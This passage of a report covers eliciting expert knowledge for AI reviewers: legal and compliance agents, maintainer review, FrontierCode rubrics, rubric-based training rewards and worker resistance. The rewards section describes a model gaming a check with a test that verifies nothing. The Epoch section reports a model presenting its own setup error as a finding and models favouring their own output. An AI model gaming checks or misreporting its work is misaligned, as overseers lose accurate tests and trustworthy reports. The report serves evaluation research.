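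The assistant mainly reduced false alarms. For the first requirement, students working alone rejected about 71 cases, 42 of them wrongly, while those with the assistant rejected about 54, 23 of them wrongly. The changes in recall are less certain because there were few faults. Students overruled most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but in a few cases they accepted a mistake that students working alone had avoided.

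The students had less experience than court staff but could spend up to ten minutes on each case, so the benefit in a real court could be larger or smaller. The requirements came mostly from written law, and a reviewer could check them against documents. The study therefore shows that AI can help people apply well-defined standards, but it doesn't test whether AI can learn an expert's unwritten ones.

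### An agent that learned from compliance experts

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to Meta's. It decides whether users of TikTok Pay, a payment service, are the people listed under similar names on a watchlist. When the agent is unsure, it asks a compliance expert for a verdict, a rule or an explanation. It stores the answer with a date and marks older knowledge that the answer contradicts.

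The researchers tested the agent on 11,846 real cases in chronological order. Of these cases, 156 were true matches. The false alarm counts and precision figures in the table are calculated from the researchers' published rates.

| Version, using GPT-4o | True matches found, out of 156 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert knowledge | 110 | 4,046 | 2.6% |
| Expert knowledge loaded in advance, equivalent to 1,000 questions | 130 | 2,967 | 4.2% |
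| Up to 1,000 questions to experts | 139 | 2,308 | 5.7% |
| As many questions as the agent wanted (3,121) | 147 | 1,386 | 9.6% |

Expert knowledge clearly helped, and the agent gained more from asking about difficult cases than from receiving a similar amount of knowledge in advance. With 100 questions, the agent found 130 true matches. When experts gave verdicts without reasons, it found only 124 and raised about 330 more false alarms. Without the step that resolves contradictions, it found 125.

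Even the best version missed nine true matches, and more than 90% of its reported matches were wrong because true matches were rare. The researchers gave human experts a perfect score, presumably because they treated the experts' verdicts as the correct answers. A model newer than GPT-4o might do better.

*ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports much higher figures for a system that looks for gaps between new financial regulations and a company's policies. Over four months at one financial institution, its estimated recall was 96.0% and its estimated precision was 90.7%. On a smaller test set with known answers, the version tuned for use at the institution found 91.2% of the most serious gaps with a precision of 72.8%.

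High precision doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) describes a 2025 trial in Kenya in which an AI checked clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and considered about 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% partly. Among the 9,347 patients in the final analysis, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

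### A convincing test of Meta's agent

A convincing evaluation would use new requests received after the agent's files had been frozen. The agent and an expert would assess each request separately, without help at checkpoints. Other experts would then judge both assessments in the same format, without knowing which was which, as the judges did for MYCIN. They would need access to the product and its documents to find facts that both assessments had left out.

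Running the agent with its original files and again with the corrected ones would show how much the corrections helped. The results should include recall, precision, and how often the agent disagrees with an expert, compared with how often two experts disagree. They should also count escalated requests separately, because an agent that passes every difficult question to a person can look very accurate on the rest.

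The company should also look for errors later. Worledge and colleagues studied 188 cases that had all ended in a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% should have led to a smaller award. Using the court's decisions as the correct answers would have hidden these errors.

Meta could have experts re-examine a random sample of the assessments in which the agent found no problem. If they checked 300 and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1%.

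## Turning maintainers' standards into scored checklists: FrontierCode

Most of the coding experiments described so far counted a change as successful if it passed tests. Maintainers also reject code that works but ignores the project's conventions or will be awkward to change later. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has had maintainers turn these standards into rubrics for a benchmark called FrontierCode.

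### Code that passes its tests and is still refused

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would refuse working code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 past problems from 12 open-source Python projects, in which a program grades each fix by running tests. METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failed ones to check whether good fixes were failing the tests.

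The maintainers accepted only about a third to a half of the fixes that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were verbose or did not follow the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, so some of the rejections were due to weak tests rather than unwritten standards.

The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The models' test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates.

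The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. Human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, but each model had only one attempt. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though they would normally require tests.

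Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. In METR's sample, maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

### How a maintainer writes a rubric

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers created 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each task took over 40 hours, so the set took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

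The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's general guidelines on testing and style. It has to infer everything else from the code, as a new contributor would. The maintainer's rubric divides the criteria into blockers, which a change must meet for the maintainer to accept it, and non-blockers, such as readability, which usually aren't required. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.

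Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, clears all the blockers in four and earns 80% of the available weight in each of those. Its pass rate is 40%, but its score is 32%. The published scores therefore don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would accept.

A rubric can combine several kinds of check:

| Question | Check | The change passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Run the maintainer's tests | The tests pass |
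| Does it work, if the agent has organised the code differently? | A language model adapts the tests to the agent's code, then a program runs them | The adapted tests pass |
| Does it build cleanly and leave other features intact? | Run the project's own commands | There are no errors |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | Run them on the original code | The tests fail |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Compare the files and number of lines changed with set limits | It stays within the limits |
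| Does it follow the project's conventions? | A language model compares it with a written instruction | The model's score is high enough |

The second check deals with superficial differences. If the maintainer's tests call a function "read_date" and the agent has named it "parse_date", a language model can change the name in the tests so that they still test what the function does. The fourth check is useful because a test that passes on the faulty code can't detect the fault.

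Maintainers then test their own rubrics by playing a lazy or hostile programmer and trying to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin looks for further loopholes. Each maintainer also writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. ATTENDING's designer faced the same problem of rigidity with anaesthetic plans.

To calibrate the checklist, the maintainer writes four solutions of different quality, meant to score from 0 to 100%. If the two middle solutions get the same score although one is clearly better, the maintainer has to add a criterion or change the weights. An experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher then review the task and usually send it back at least once.

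These exercises may also be a good way to draw out maintainers' tacit knowledge. A maintainer who sees a poor solution score well has to say what is wrong with it, as Digital's experts did when XCON made a mistake.

Lu and colleagues say FrontierCode's checks make 81% fewer errors than those in SWE-Bench Pro, a comparable set of tasks. They describe this figure in one place as counting bad solutions wrongly accepted, and in another as also counting good solutions wrongly rejected, so it is unclear how much less often FrontierCode rejects good work.

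### Two warnings that look the same

One task comes from a C++ program that works with descriptions of data formats and prints warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer wanted a single function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the word "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the output channel for problems. The agent had to write the function and use it for every warning.

Some warnings run over several lines. Here is a shortened version with invented messages:

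```cpp
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This command removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other programs may need them.\n";

// Refused
LOG_WARNING() << "This command removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other programs may need them.\n";
```

In C++, std::cerr writes to standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, which fails a blocker.

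The difference matters if the project later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file. That one edit redirects every warning in the accepted version. With the refused version, the first line goes to the file, but the second still appears on the user's screen, without the word "warning:" or any hint of what "them" refers to. A test that compares today's output can't detect this problem.

The principle, which programmers call encapsulation, is that code which uses a function should not depend on how that function works inside. It is well known, and the task description begins with the word "Encapsulate". Opus 4.8 could presumably have explained the principle if asked, but it lacked the maintainer's sense that the principle applied to the later lines of a message, and that breaking it was serious enough to refuse the change. Another maintainer might have accepted the change and tidied up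 those lines afterwards. This is the same kind of judgement as the master baker's about tolerable imperfection, and here the maintainer has written it down, though only for one change.

### Scores from June to November 2026

Cognition has published three versions of FrontierCode. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *FrontierCode 1.1* that version 1.1 gives zero to an agent that finds the answer online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder version that has 43% more blockers and draws its tasks from 55% more projects.

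| Date | Version | Tasks | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.0 | 50 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8, best at launch | 13.4% |
| June | 1.0 | 100 hardest | Claude Opus 4.8, best at launch | 34.3% |
| June | 1.0 | All 150 | Claude Opus 4.8, best at launch | 51.8% |
| June | 1.0 | 50 hardest | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| September | 1.1 | 100 hardest | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| October | 1.1 | 100 hardest | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
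| October | 2.0 | New set | Claude Opus 5.5, best at launch | 45.5% |
| November | 2.0 | New set | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported the Fable 5 figure. The 13.4% and 49.1% scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that scores almost quadrupled in five months. The model that scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks scored 51.8% on the full set the same day. Like-for-like comparisons still show fast progress. Fable 5, which Anthropic released the day after FrontierCode's launch, more than doubled the best score on the hardest tasks. On version 2.0, the best score rose by 3.6 points between October and November.

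Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training. OpenAI found this problem with SWE-bench Verified, where every leading model it tested could reproduce original human fixes. But because the tasks are private, outsiders can't judge whether the rubrics are sensible.

### One rubric for one task

Graders use a FrontierCode rubric to judge solutions to a problem that the maintainer has already studied for a week, but the rubric doesn't help a reviewer work out what to look for in the next change. The criterion about multi-line warnings is useless for a change that contains no warnings, and a maintainer can't spend 40 hours on a rubric for each change. A pathologist's ripple-down rule, by contrast, applies to every later patient who meets its conditions.

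To build a general reviewer from these rubrics, someone would have to infer the principle behind each criterion. From the warning example, they might write, "When a change introduces a shared function, check that no code relies on how the function works inside." They would then have to test that rule on other changes, including some where relying on those details is acceptable. When GA technologies had a language model do something similar with review comments, the model supplied much of the content itself.

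Version 2.0 moves slightly towards general principles. When Cognition's researchers sorted the criteria, they noticed a group they call thoroughness, which covers things an agent should infer without being told, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs and not only in the place the user mentioned. A reviewer could check for this in almost any change. But because it is general good practice, it is also the kind of knowledge that least requires a project's own experts.

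The calibration solutions might be more useful than the rubrics for building a reviewer. If every task has four, maintainers have already judged the quality of 600 solutions for the original 150 tasks. Researchers could show an AI reviewer the four solutions to a task without the rubric and ask it to rank them. Random guessing would give the right order one time in 24, on average. If the reviewer often matched the maintainer's order on projects it had not seen, it would have learned something that applies beyond the individual verdicts.

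FrontierCode also shows that past decisions can be an unreliable standard. In 60% of the tasks in version 1.0 and 80% of those in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the software project had accepted. Some accepted changes mishandled unusual cases, and one contained a security hole, which an AI agent found while auditing the tasks. Maintainers evidently apply a higher standard when they have 40 hours than in an ordinary review, so an AI trained to copy their ordinary verdicts would learn the lower standard.

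### How often experts agree

METR's 68% is a rough measure of how consistent maintainers' verdicts are. It probably understates their consistency, because the reviewers lacked the project's automatic checks and were looking at old code, and standards may have changed since. The same maintainers judged about 85% of the human fixes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed with the original decision mainly over small faults. Writing a rubric settles such disagreements by marking each fault as a blocker or not, but the choice may reflect one maintainer's taste.

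Other fields have similar figures. In GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, experts compare two pieces of work without knowing which came from a person. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

It is tempting to read the 66% as meaning that the grader was wrong about a third of the time. But some of those disagreements must have been the experts' mistakes. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, each expert finds it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

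p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p = 0.82. A perfect grader would therefore agree with an expert only 82% of the time and appear wrong on the rest. If the AI grader's mistakes are also independent of the experts', its 66% agreement means it was right about 75% of the time. The gap between grader and expert is then seven points instead of five, and both could improve considerably.

On the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three experts would be right 92% of the time, or less often if they shared mistakes. A company could use a panel like this to test whether its AI reviewer is better than a single expert. Some cases, though, have no right answer because two preferences are both defensible.

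AI graders do better when the question is narrower. In HealthBench, another OpenAI test from 2025, physicians wrote criteria for judging answers to medical questions, and GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met a criterion. In five of seven subject areas, its decisions matched physicians' decisions better than the average physician's did. This suggests that a language model can apply a criterion about as well as an expert once an expert has written it. The comparison didn't test whether a model can choose the criteria or decide how much each one matters.

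The result may not carry over to every field. RAND, a policy research organisation, compared five ways of having language models grade by rubric. It notes that the models' grades can differ from experts' judgements, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical subjects, where a company would most like to save its experts' time.

### Models on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has applied rubrics to its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its researchers grade the results by hand, using the standards they apply to colleagues. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

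The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria a model misses may also be the difficult ones.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report might still meet a dozen rubric criteria for clear writing and correct arithmetic. But an experienced researcher would see the 22% and suspect the setup, which makes those criteria irrelevant. FrontierCode's blockers are meant to stop many small successes from outweighing a serious error like this.

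Epoch did hand over one task, basic chart-making, which it removed from the test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Designing an original graphic was harder. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crowded too much information into one chart, whereas Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The examples presumably didn't show what Epoch's designers had decided to leave out.

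The newest models were tested in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

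Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This matters more for review than the scores do, because companies increasingly want AI to check work that AI has written, and a reviewer with this bias would approve the kinds of faults it makes itself. A narrow criterion should reduce the problem. A model choosing the better of two warnings may favour the one it would have written, but it has little room for preference when checking whether every line goes through LOG_WARNING. Hiding the author's identity, as METR did, probably wouldn't be enough, because a model may favour work that resembles its own.

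### Rubrics as rewards in training

Companies can also use a rubric to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the well-rewarded ones become more likely. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward for its own coding model:

R = S − λC

The reward for an attempt is S − λC, where S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, C is its cost, and λ sets how heavily the cost counts. Training on this reward teaches the model to succeed at low cost. If λ is 0.05 per dollar, a success that costs $2 earns 0.90, one that costs $6 earns 0.70, and a failure that costs $2 earns −0.10.

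If S depends only on tests of the program's output, both versions of the warning earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one the maintainer wants. If a rubric score replaced S, the accepted version might earn 0.9 before deductions and the refused one would earn nothing. Over thousands of tasks, the model might generalise from the maintainers' preferences, which would overcome the limit on single-task rubrics.

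There is some evidence that rubrics work as rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. These models did better on HealthBench than models trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. But HealthBench also grades by rubric, so the result shows that such training improves rubric scores and is weaker evidence that doctors would prefer the answers.

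A model could learn to satisfy the checklist without meeting the standard behind it. For example, one check runs the agent's tests on the original code and requires them to fail. An agent could write a test that calls LOG_WARNING and checks nothing else. The original code has no such function, so the test fails there, as the check requires, but it passes on the new code even if the warnings go to the wrong place.

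A maintainer who plays the hostile programmer may well spot that trick, but a model tries far more approaches during training. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a particular loophole, about ten will find it in a training run of 10,000 attempts, and each reward makes the model more likely to use it again. Cognition uses earlier versions of SWE-2 to help find and fix weaknesses in its automatic checks during development. This should catch loopholes that such a model can find, but a check of the agent's code can't enforce a requirement that no maintainer thought to include.

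SWE-2's scores offer limited evidence that what it learned in training carried over to harder tasks, at least as far as rubrics can measure. Cognition built SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and its training added 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 (from 44.2% to 50.0%) and 6.2 points on version 2.0 (from 17.7% to 23.9%). SWE-2 was close to the leaders on version 1.1 but well behind GPT-6 Astra's 42.8% on version 2.0. Kimi K3's score fell about as far between versions, so SWE-2's drop doesn't seem to come from training that suited only the earlier test.

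A stronger test would leave rubrics out of the final judgement. Researchers could train one model with rubric rewards and another with ordinary tests. Maintainers who had written none of the rubrics would then review changes from both models, mixed with human-written changes, without knowing the source of each. If the first model's rubric scores rose but maintainers accepted no more of its changes than of the second model's, it would have learned only to satisfy the rubrics.

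## Getting people and companies to hand over what they know

Most of the methods described so far depend on experts being willing to share what they know. In 2026, employees in China and the United States resisted sharing their knowledge, often because they thought their employers would use it to replace them.

### Chinese workers asked to write "skills"

On 30 March 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a researcher in Shanghai, released a free program called colleague.skill. It turns a person's chat logs, weekly reports and documents into a skill, the kind of guidance file tested in *SkillsBench*. An agent that loads the file imitates how that person worked and wrote. Zhou built the program in under four hours and meant it to save people from repetitive work, according to the South China Morning Post.

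The World of Chinese (2026) reports that companies have begun requiring staff to package their work as skills. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) cites industry insiders who say that some companies do this as standard practice. At a gaming media company in Shandong, a departing employee agreed to let the company make a copy of him. The copy answers routine questions and prepares spreadsheets, though a source there admitted that it isn't as smart as he was. Caixin Global (2026) describes a video editor who had no say. After she resigned, she discovered that her old employer was using a clone of her voice in advertisements.

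Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, objected that a company could keep using a worker's skill file forever without paying for it. Within days she released a program called "anti-distillation skill", which removes the valuable parts of a file before its author hands it over. Hou's newspaper, China Daily, tried it on some advice about feature writing. The original advice was to open with a specific scene in which a character's words or decisions reveal the theme. The program replaced this with the true but useless statement that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants.

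An engineer could do the same to a guide for an AI reviewer. "Never delete a deprecated value, because old records depend on it" would become "Consider the wider effects before deleting anything." Checking that every file path exists, as Meta did with its guides, wouldn't reveal this. A company could compare the AI's reviews with and without the guide, as GA technologies did with past discussions. If the guide made no difference, the company would know it was worthless, but not whether the engineer had held something back.

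The Chinese authorities have mostly responded to the wider fear of job losses. In a case published in June, a court in Guangzhou ruled that a technology company had illegally dismissed a graphic designer after AI took over his work. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that he received 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of his severance pay. The judge said that companies should offer such employees retraining or another post before ending their contracts. In October, the State Council told local governments to be prudent about how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI (Farquharson, *China's AI Jobs Problem*, 2026), but neither this instruction nor the court ruling settles who owns a skill file.

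### Meta records its employees at work

Meta tried to collect knowledge without asking its employees to write anything. In April 2026 it announced that it would install software on its US employees' computers to record their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and take occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes a memo explaining that Meta's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

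The company also had larger plans. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that agents would do most of the work while people directed and reviewed it, and that the agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". This would be elicitation by correction, done in the background. But a recording of an engineer restoring a deleted line doesn't show why she restored it.

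Meta promised to use the recordings only to train models and never to assess performance. That didn't address employees' main fear, which was losing their jobs, and Meta was about to lay off 10% of its workforce. The fear was reasonable, since executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% and having AI take over much of the daily work, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).

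At first Bosworth told employees that they could not opt out on their work laptops. By June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, and Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Some employees, including those who handled sensitive material, could ask for a full exemption, according to Digit.fyi.

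Later that month, an engineer found that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta then paused the programme, as *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June. It was still suspended in September, and by then the petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that participation would be optional if the programme returned, and that Meta hadn't said whether it had trained any models on the data.

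Meta also dropped its plans for a second round of layoffs in November. The revolt probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because internal data also suggested that the agents weren't delivering the expected productivity gains.

### OpenAI's contractors and their old files

In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data, were asking contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs. They wanted the actual document, spreadsheet or code, along with a description of the task, so that OpenAI could compare its agents with human professionals. Contractors had to remove confidential and personal information first, and could submit invented examples instead of real work. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that a lab taking this approach was putting itself at great risk, because it had to trust contractors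 to decide what was confidential.

The danger here is that people share too much, because the contractor gets paid while most of any harm falls on a former employer who isn't consulted. Deleting names doesn't remove the harm, because the valuable part of a pricing spreadsheet, for example, may be its formulas.

Paying by the task also means paying for files whether or not they contain any expertise. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. They may not have been the people who had uploaded old files, but people paid to upload files face the same temptation. *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance in China pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (roughly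 $15 to $73) for tasks that can take hours, and keep broad rights to reuse the results.

### Why a bonus is not enough

In an invented example, a specialist earns 40,000 a year more than her colleagues because her knowledge is rare. Her firm wants to capture that knowledge for an AI reviewer. She sees a 60% chance that this would halve her premium, so her expected loss is 0.6 × 20,000 = 12,000 a year. The firm would gain 100,000 a year, including anything it saved on her pay. It offers her a one-time bonus of 5,000, which covers her expected loss for five months.

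The table follows both sides for five years, ignoring interest and assuming that her estimate of the risk is right.

| Offer | Specialist's expected gain or loss | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single bonus of 5,000 | −55,000 | 495,000 |
| 15,000 a year for five years | +15,000 | 425,000 |
| 15,000 a year, but the firm stops after one year | −45,000 | 485,000 |
| Bonus of 5,000 and a guarantee of her full premium | +5,000 | 435,000 |

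Many deals would benefit both sides, but the third row shows why they may not reach one. Once the firm has her knowledge, it does better by ending the payments, and she can't take the knowledge back. If she expects this, she will refuse the second offer too, or accept it and leave the best parts out of the file.

*Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (Connelly et al., 2012) identified three ways people hide knowledge from colleagues: playing dumb, giving a reason for not sharing, and evasion, which includes supplying something less useful than the person asked for, as Deng's program does automatically. The study also found that people hide more from colleagues they distrust, so how a company has treated its staff may matter as much as the sum it offers. An employer's request for a permanent file could well provoke more hiding than a colleague's question, since the file can replace the person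 who supplies it.

### What might persuade her

A guarantee of her pay would also help her judge whether the firm means its reassurances, which the table doesn't show. If the firm believes that the risk to her premium is only 10%, it would expect a five-year guarantee to cost 10,000, although she values it at 60,000. A firm that means its reassurances can therefore offer one cheaply, so a refusal gives her a reason to doubt them. The guarantee has to be in a contract she can enforce. The Guangzhou ruling gives Chinese workers a weaker version of this protection, but Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state lacks the capacity or interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

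Some Chinese experts advocate "data dividends", continuing payments that would give workers a share of the value of their extracted skills. It is hard to work out what one person's contribution is worth, and with trained weights it may be close to impossible. With written rules, a company can count how often each one leads to a correction, as GA technologies did. But paying by that count would encourage experts to write rules that fire as often as possible. The warning about deprecated values, which might prevent one disaster in five years, would earn its author almost nothing.

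Ownership might give her more bargaining power. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University told Hou that employers and employees should settle by contract who owns a skill. If the specialist licensed hers to the firm for a year at a time, the firm would have to stop using it when the payments stopped. She would still find it hard to tell whether the firm had stopped, because a rewritten copy needn't mention her name.

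Giving experts credit for their contributions costs the firm little and suits people who care more about their reputation than this year's pay, such as open-source maintainers. It wouldn't reassure someone who expects to lose her job.

Paying experts to keep the knowledge correct is more promising, since it goes out of date anyway, as XCON's did. A specialist who owns a guide, approves changes to it and handles the cases it doesn't cover still has something to sell after the first version is finished, so she has a reason to make the guide work. The pathologists who wrote ripple-down rules also benefited from their own system, because each rule saved them from correcting the same comment again.

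This won't protect everyone. A firm with ten specialists may need only two to maintain the guide, which leaves the other eight with the same reason to resist as before.

### What the law allows

Experts who are willing to share what they know may not be free to, because some of it may be an employer's trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. People can generally take their skill and experience to a new job, but not a former employer's secrets. For example, an engineer can teach an AI reviewer that stored data can depend on deprecated values, but she could breach her duty of confidentiality by telling it which values matter in her last employer's pipeline.

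A company that receives the knowledge can also be sued. Apple has accused OpenAI of taking its secrets through people OpenAI hired, and in August said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used confidential information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI has since countersued (Hines, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*). In another case, a judge dismissed xAI's claims against OpenAI because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used information from xAI's former staff, and xAI may not amend its complaint again (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). A company that asks people to upload files from their old jobs would presumably find it harder to argue that it didn't know what it was getting.

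Privacy law limits what an employer can collect from its own staff. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires the data processing to be necessary for managing employees, and an AI clone of an employee with a recognisable voice or style may infringe personality rights under the Civil Code. Caixin Global says the biggest obstacle is proving that a company trained a model on a particular person's data. In Europe, employers must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation. The Next Web reported that Meta's software, though installed in the United States, was collecting far more data about European employees than Meta had acknowledged. The software could collect their data whenever an American employee opened a message from a European colleague.

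A company that sends interviews or code to an outside AI provider may breach its promises to clients, and it could weaken its claim to have protected its own secrets. A contract that stops the provider from keeping the material or training on it reduces both risks. The company can also keep the material in-house by running a model on its own computers, though the best open models are some months behind the leading ones.

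### An agent that questions the staff

A company may not know whom to ask. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that finds out by talking to employees. The agent has to describe a table of company data, including what each column means. It starts by asking an employee near the bottom of the hierarchy a question, then rewrites its description, scores it and looks for gaps. If the employee mentions a colleague who might know more, the agent talks to that person next.

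The researchers tested it in 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees, with GPT-4o mini playing every employee. One person in each company started out knowing the whole table. Parts of it then spread to others according to a model of infection, in which people become less likely to pass on a fact over time. The agent made about 9 contacts on average in companies of 20 and about 36 in companies of 200, sometimes returning to the same person.

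The agent achieved what Zuin and colleagues call full-knowledge recall in 820 runs (94.9%), which requires only that its final description mention every column. The agent was given the column names at the start, so a description could pass without explaining the columns correctly. A language model compared the descriptions with the originals and rated them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence. The test also concerns private knowledge of what the columns contain, so it provides little evidence about judgement.

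The simulated employees had personalities, but they had no jobs to lose and no stated reason to withhold information. Suppose three people know what each of 20 columns means, and each independently withholds any given fact 30% of the time. The agent misses a fact only if all three withhold it, which happens 2.7% of the time. Even so, it recovers all 20 facts in only 58% of companies. If only one person knows each fact, the agent misses 30% of them on average. Evasive answers would do more damage than silence, because the agent may accept them and stop asking. Zuin and colleagues have begun a trial with real employees at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work. They report better documentation so far but give no figures.

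The agent spoke to the person who knew everything in only about 30% of runs, and usually succeeded without them. So a single expert can't protect her premium by keeping quiet if her knowledge has already spread. The specialist in the example would lose an expected 60,000 over five years. But if she were 92% sure that her colleagues would supply the same knowledge anyway, refusing would save her only 4,800, so she might as well take the bonus. Her colleagues can reason the same way, which helps explain why Meta's employees organised a petition instead of each refusing alone.

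### Experts who are about to leave

People close to retirement have less to lose. If the specialist has one year left, her expected loss is 12,000 instead of 60,000, and a modest bonus could cover it unless she hopes to sell the same knowledge later as a consultant.

*Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system for the energy industry, where by one estimate up to half of the experienced workforce at major oil and gas companies may retire within a decade. Experts would give interviews of 60 to 90 minutes and think aloud while solving problems. A language model would sort the transcripts into facts, rules for making decisions, signs of trouble and lessons learned, and the expert would check each item before it went into a searchable collection. Cervera aims to cut training time for new staff by more than 20%, but the system has no results yet.

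The terms are the most useful part of the proposal. The expert gives written consent that specifies what the system will capture, who may use it and for how long, and signs a separate agreement about ownership. Voice cloning needs its own consent. The expert can also have everything deleted later, including from any models derived from it. Removing one person's contribution from trained weights may mean retraining the model, so a company that wants to keep this promise should store the knowledge as text, which is easy to delete.

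The design uses outside services to process the transcripts and store the results. Its filters remove personal details from documents, but they would leave in what may be the most important secrets, such as the pressure at which a particular turbine fails.

A retired expert also stops learning. If 40% of the knowledge changes each year, and every item is equally likely to change, only about 22% of what the expert knew is still current three years after retirement, and someone has to work out which parts those are.

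### Who becomes the next expert

Junior staff learn to judge work partly by reviewing it and having their own reviewed. Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013 and found that it spread knowledge through the team as well as catching faults. If an AI takes over routine reviews, the company may keep its current experts but stop producing new ones.

Some evidence supports this worry. Beane (2019), in *Shadow Learning*, studied surgeons in training at hospitals that had introduced surgical robots. With a robot, a senior surgeon could do nearly the whole operation alone, so trainees mostly watched. Only a minority became skilled, often by practising in ways the hospitals didn't officially approve of. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz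 afterwards, against 67% for those without. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code.

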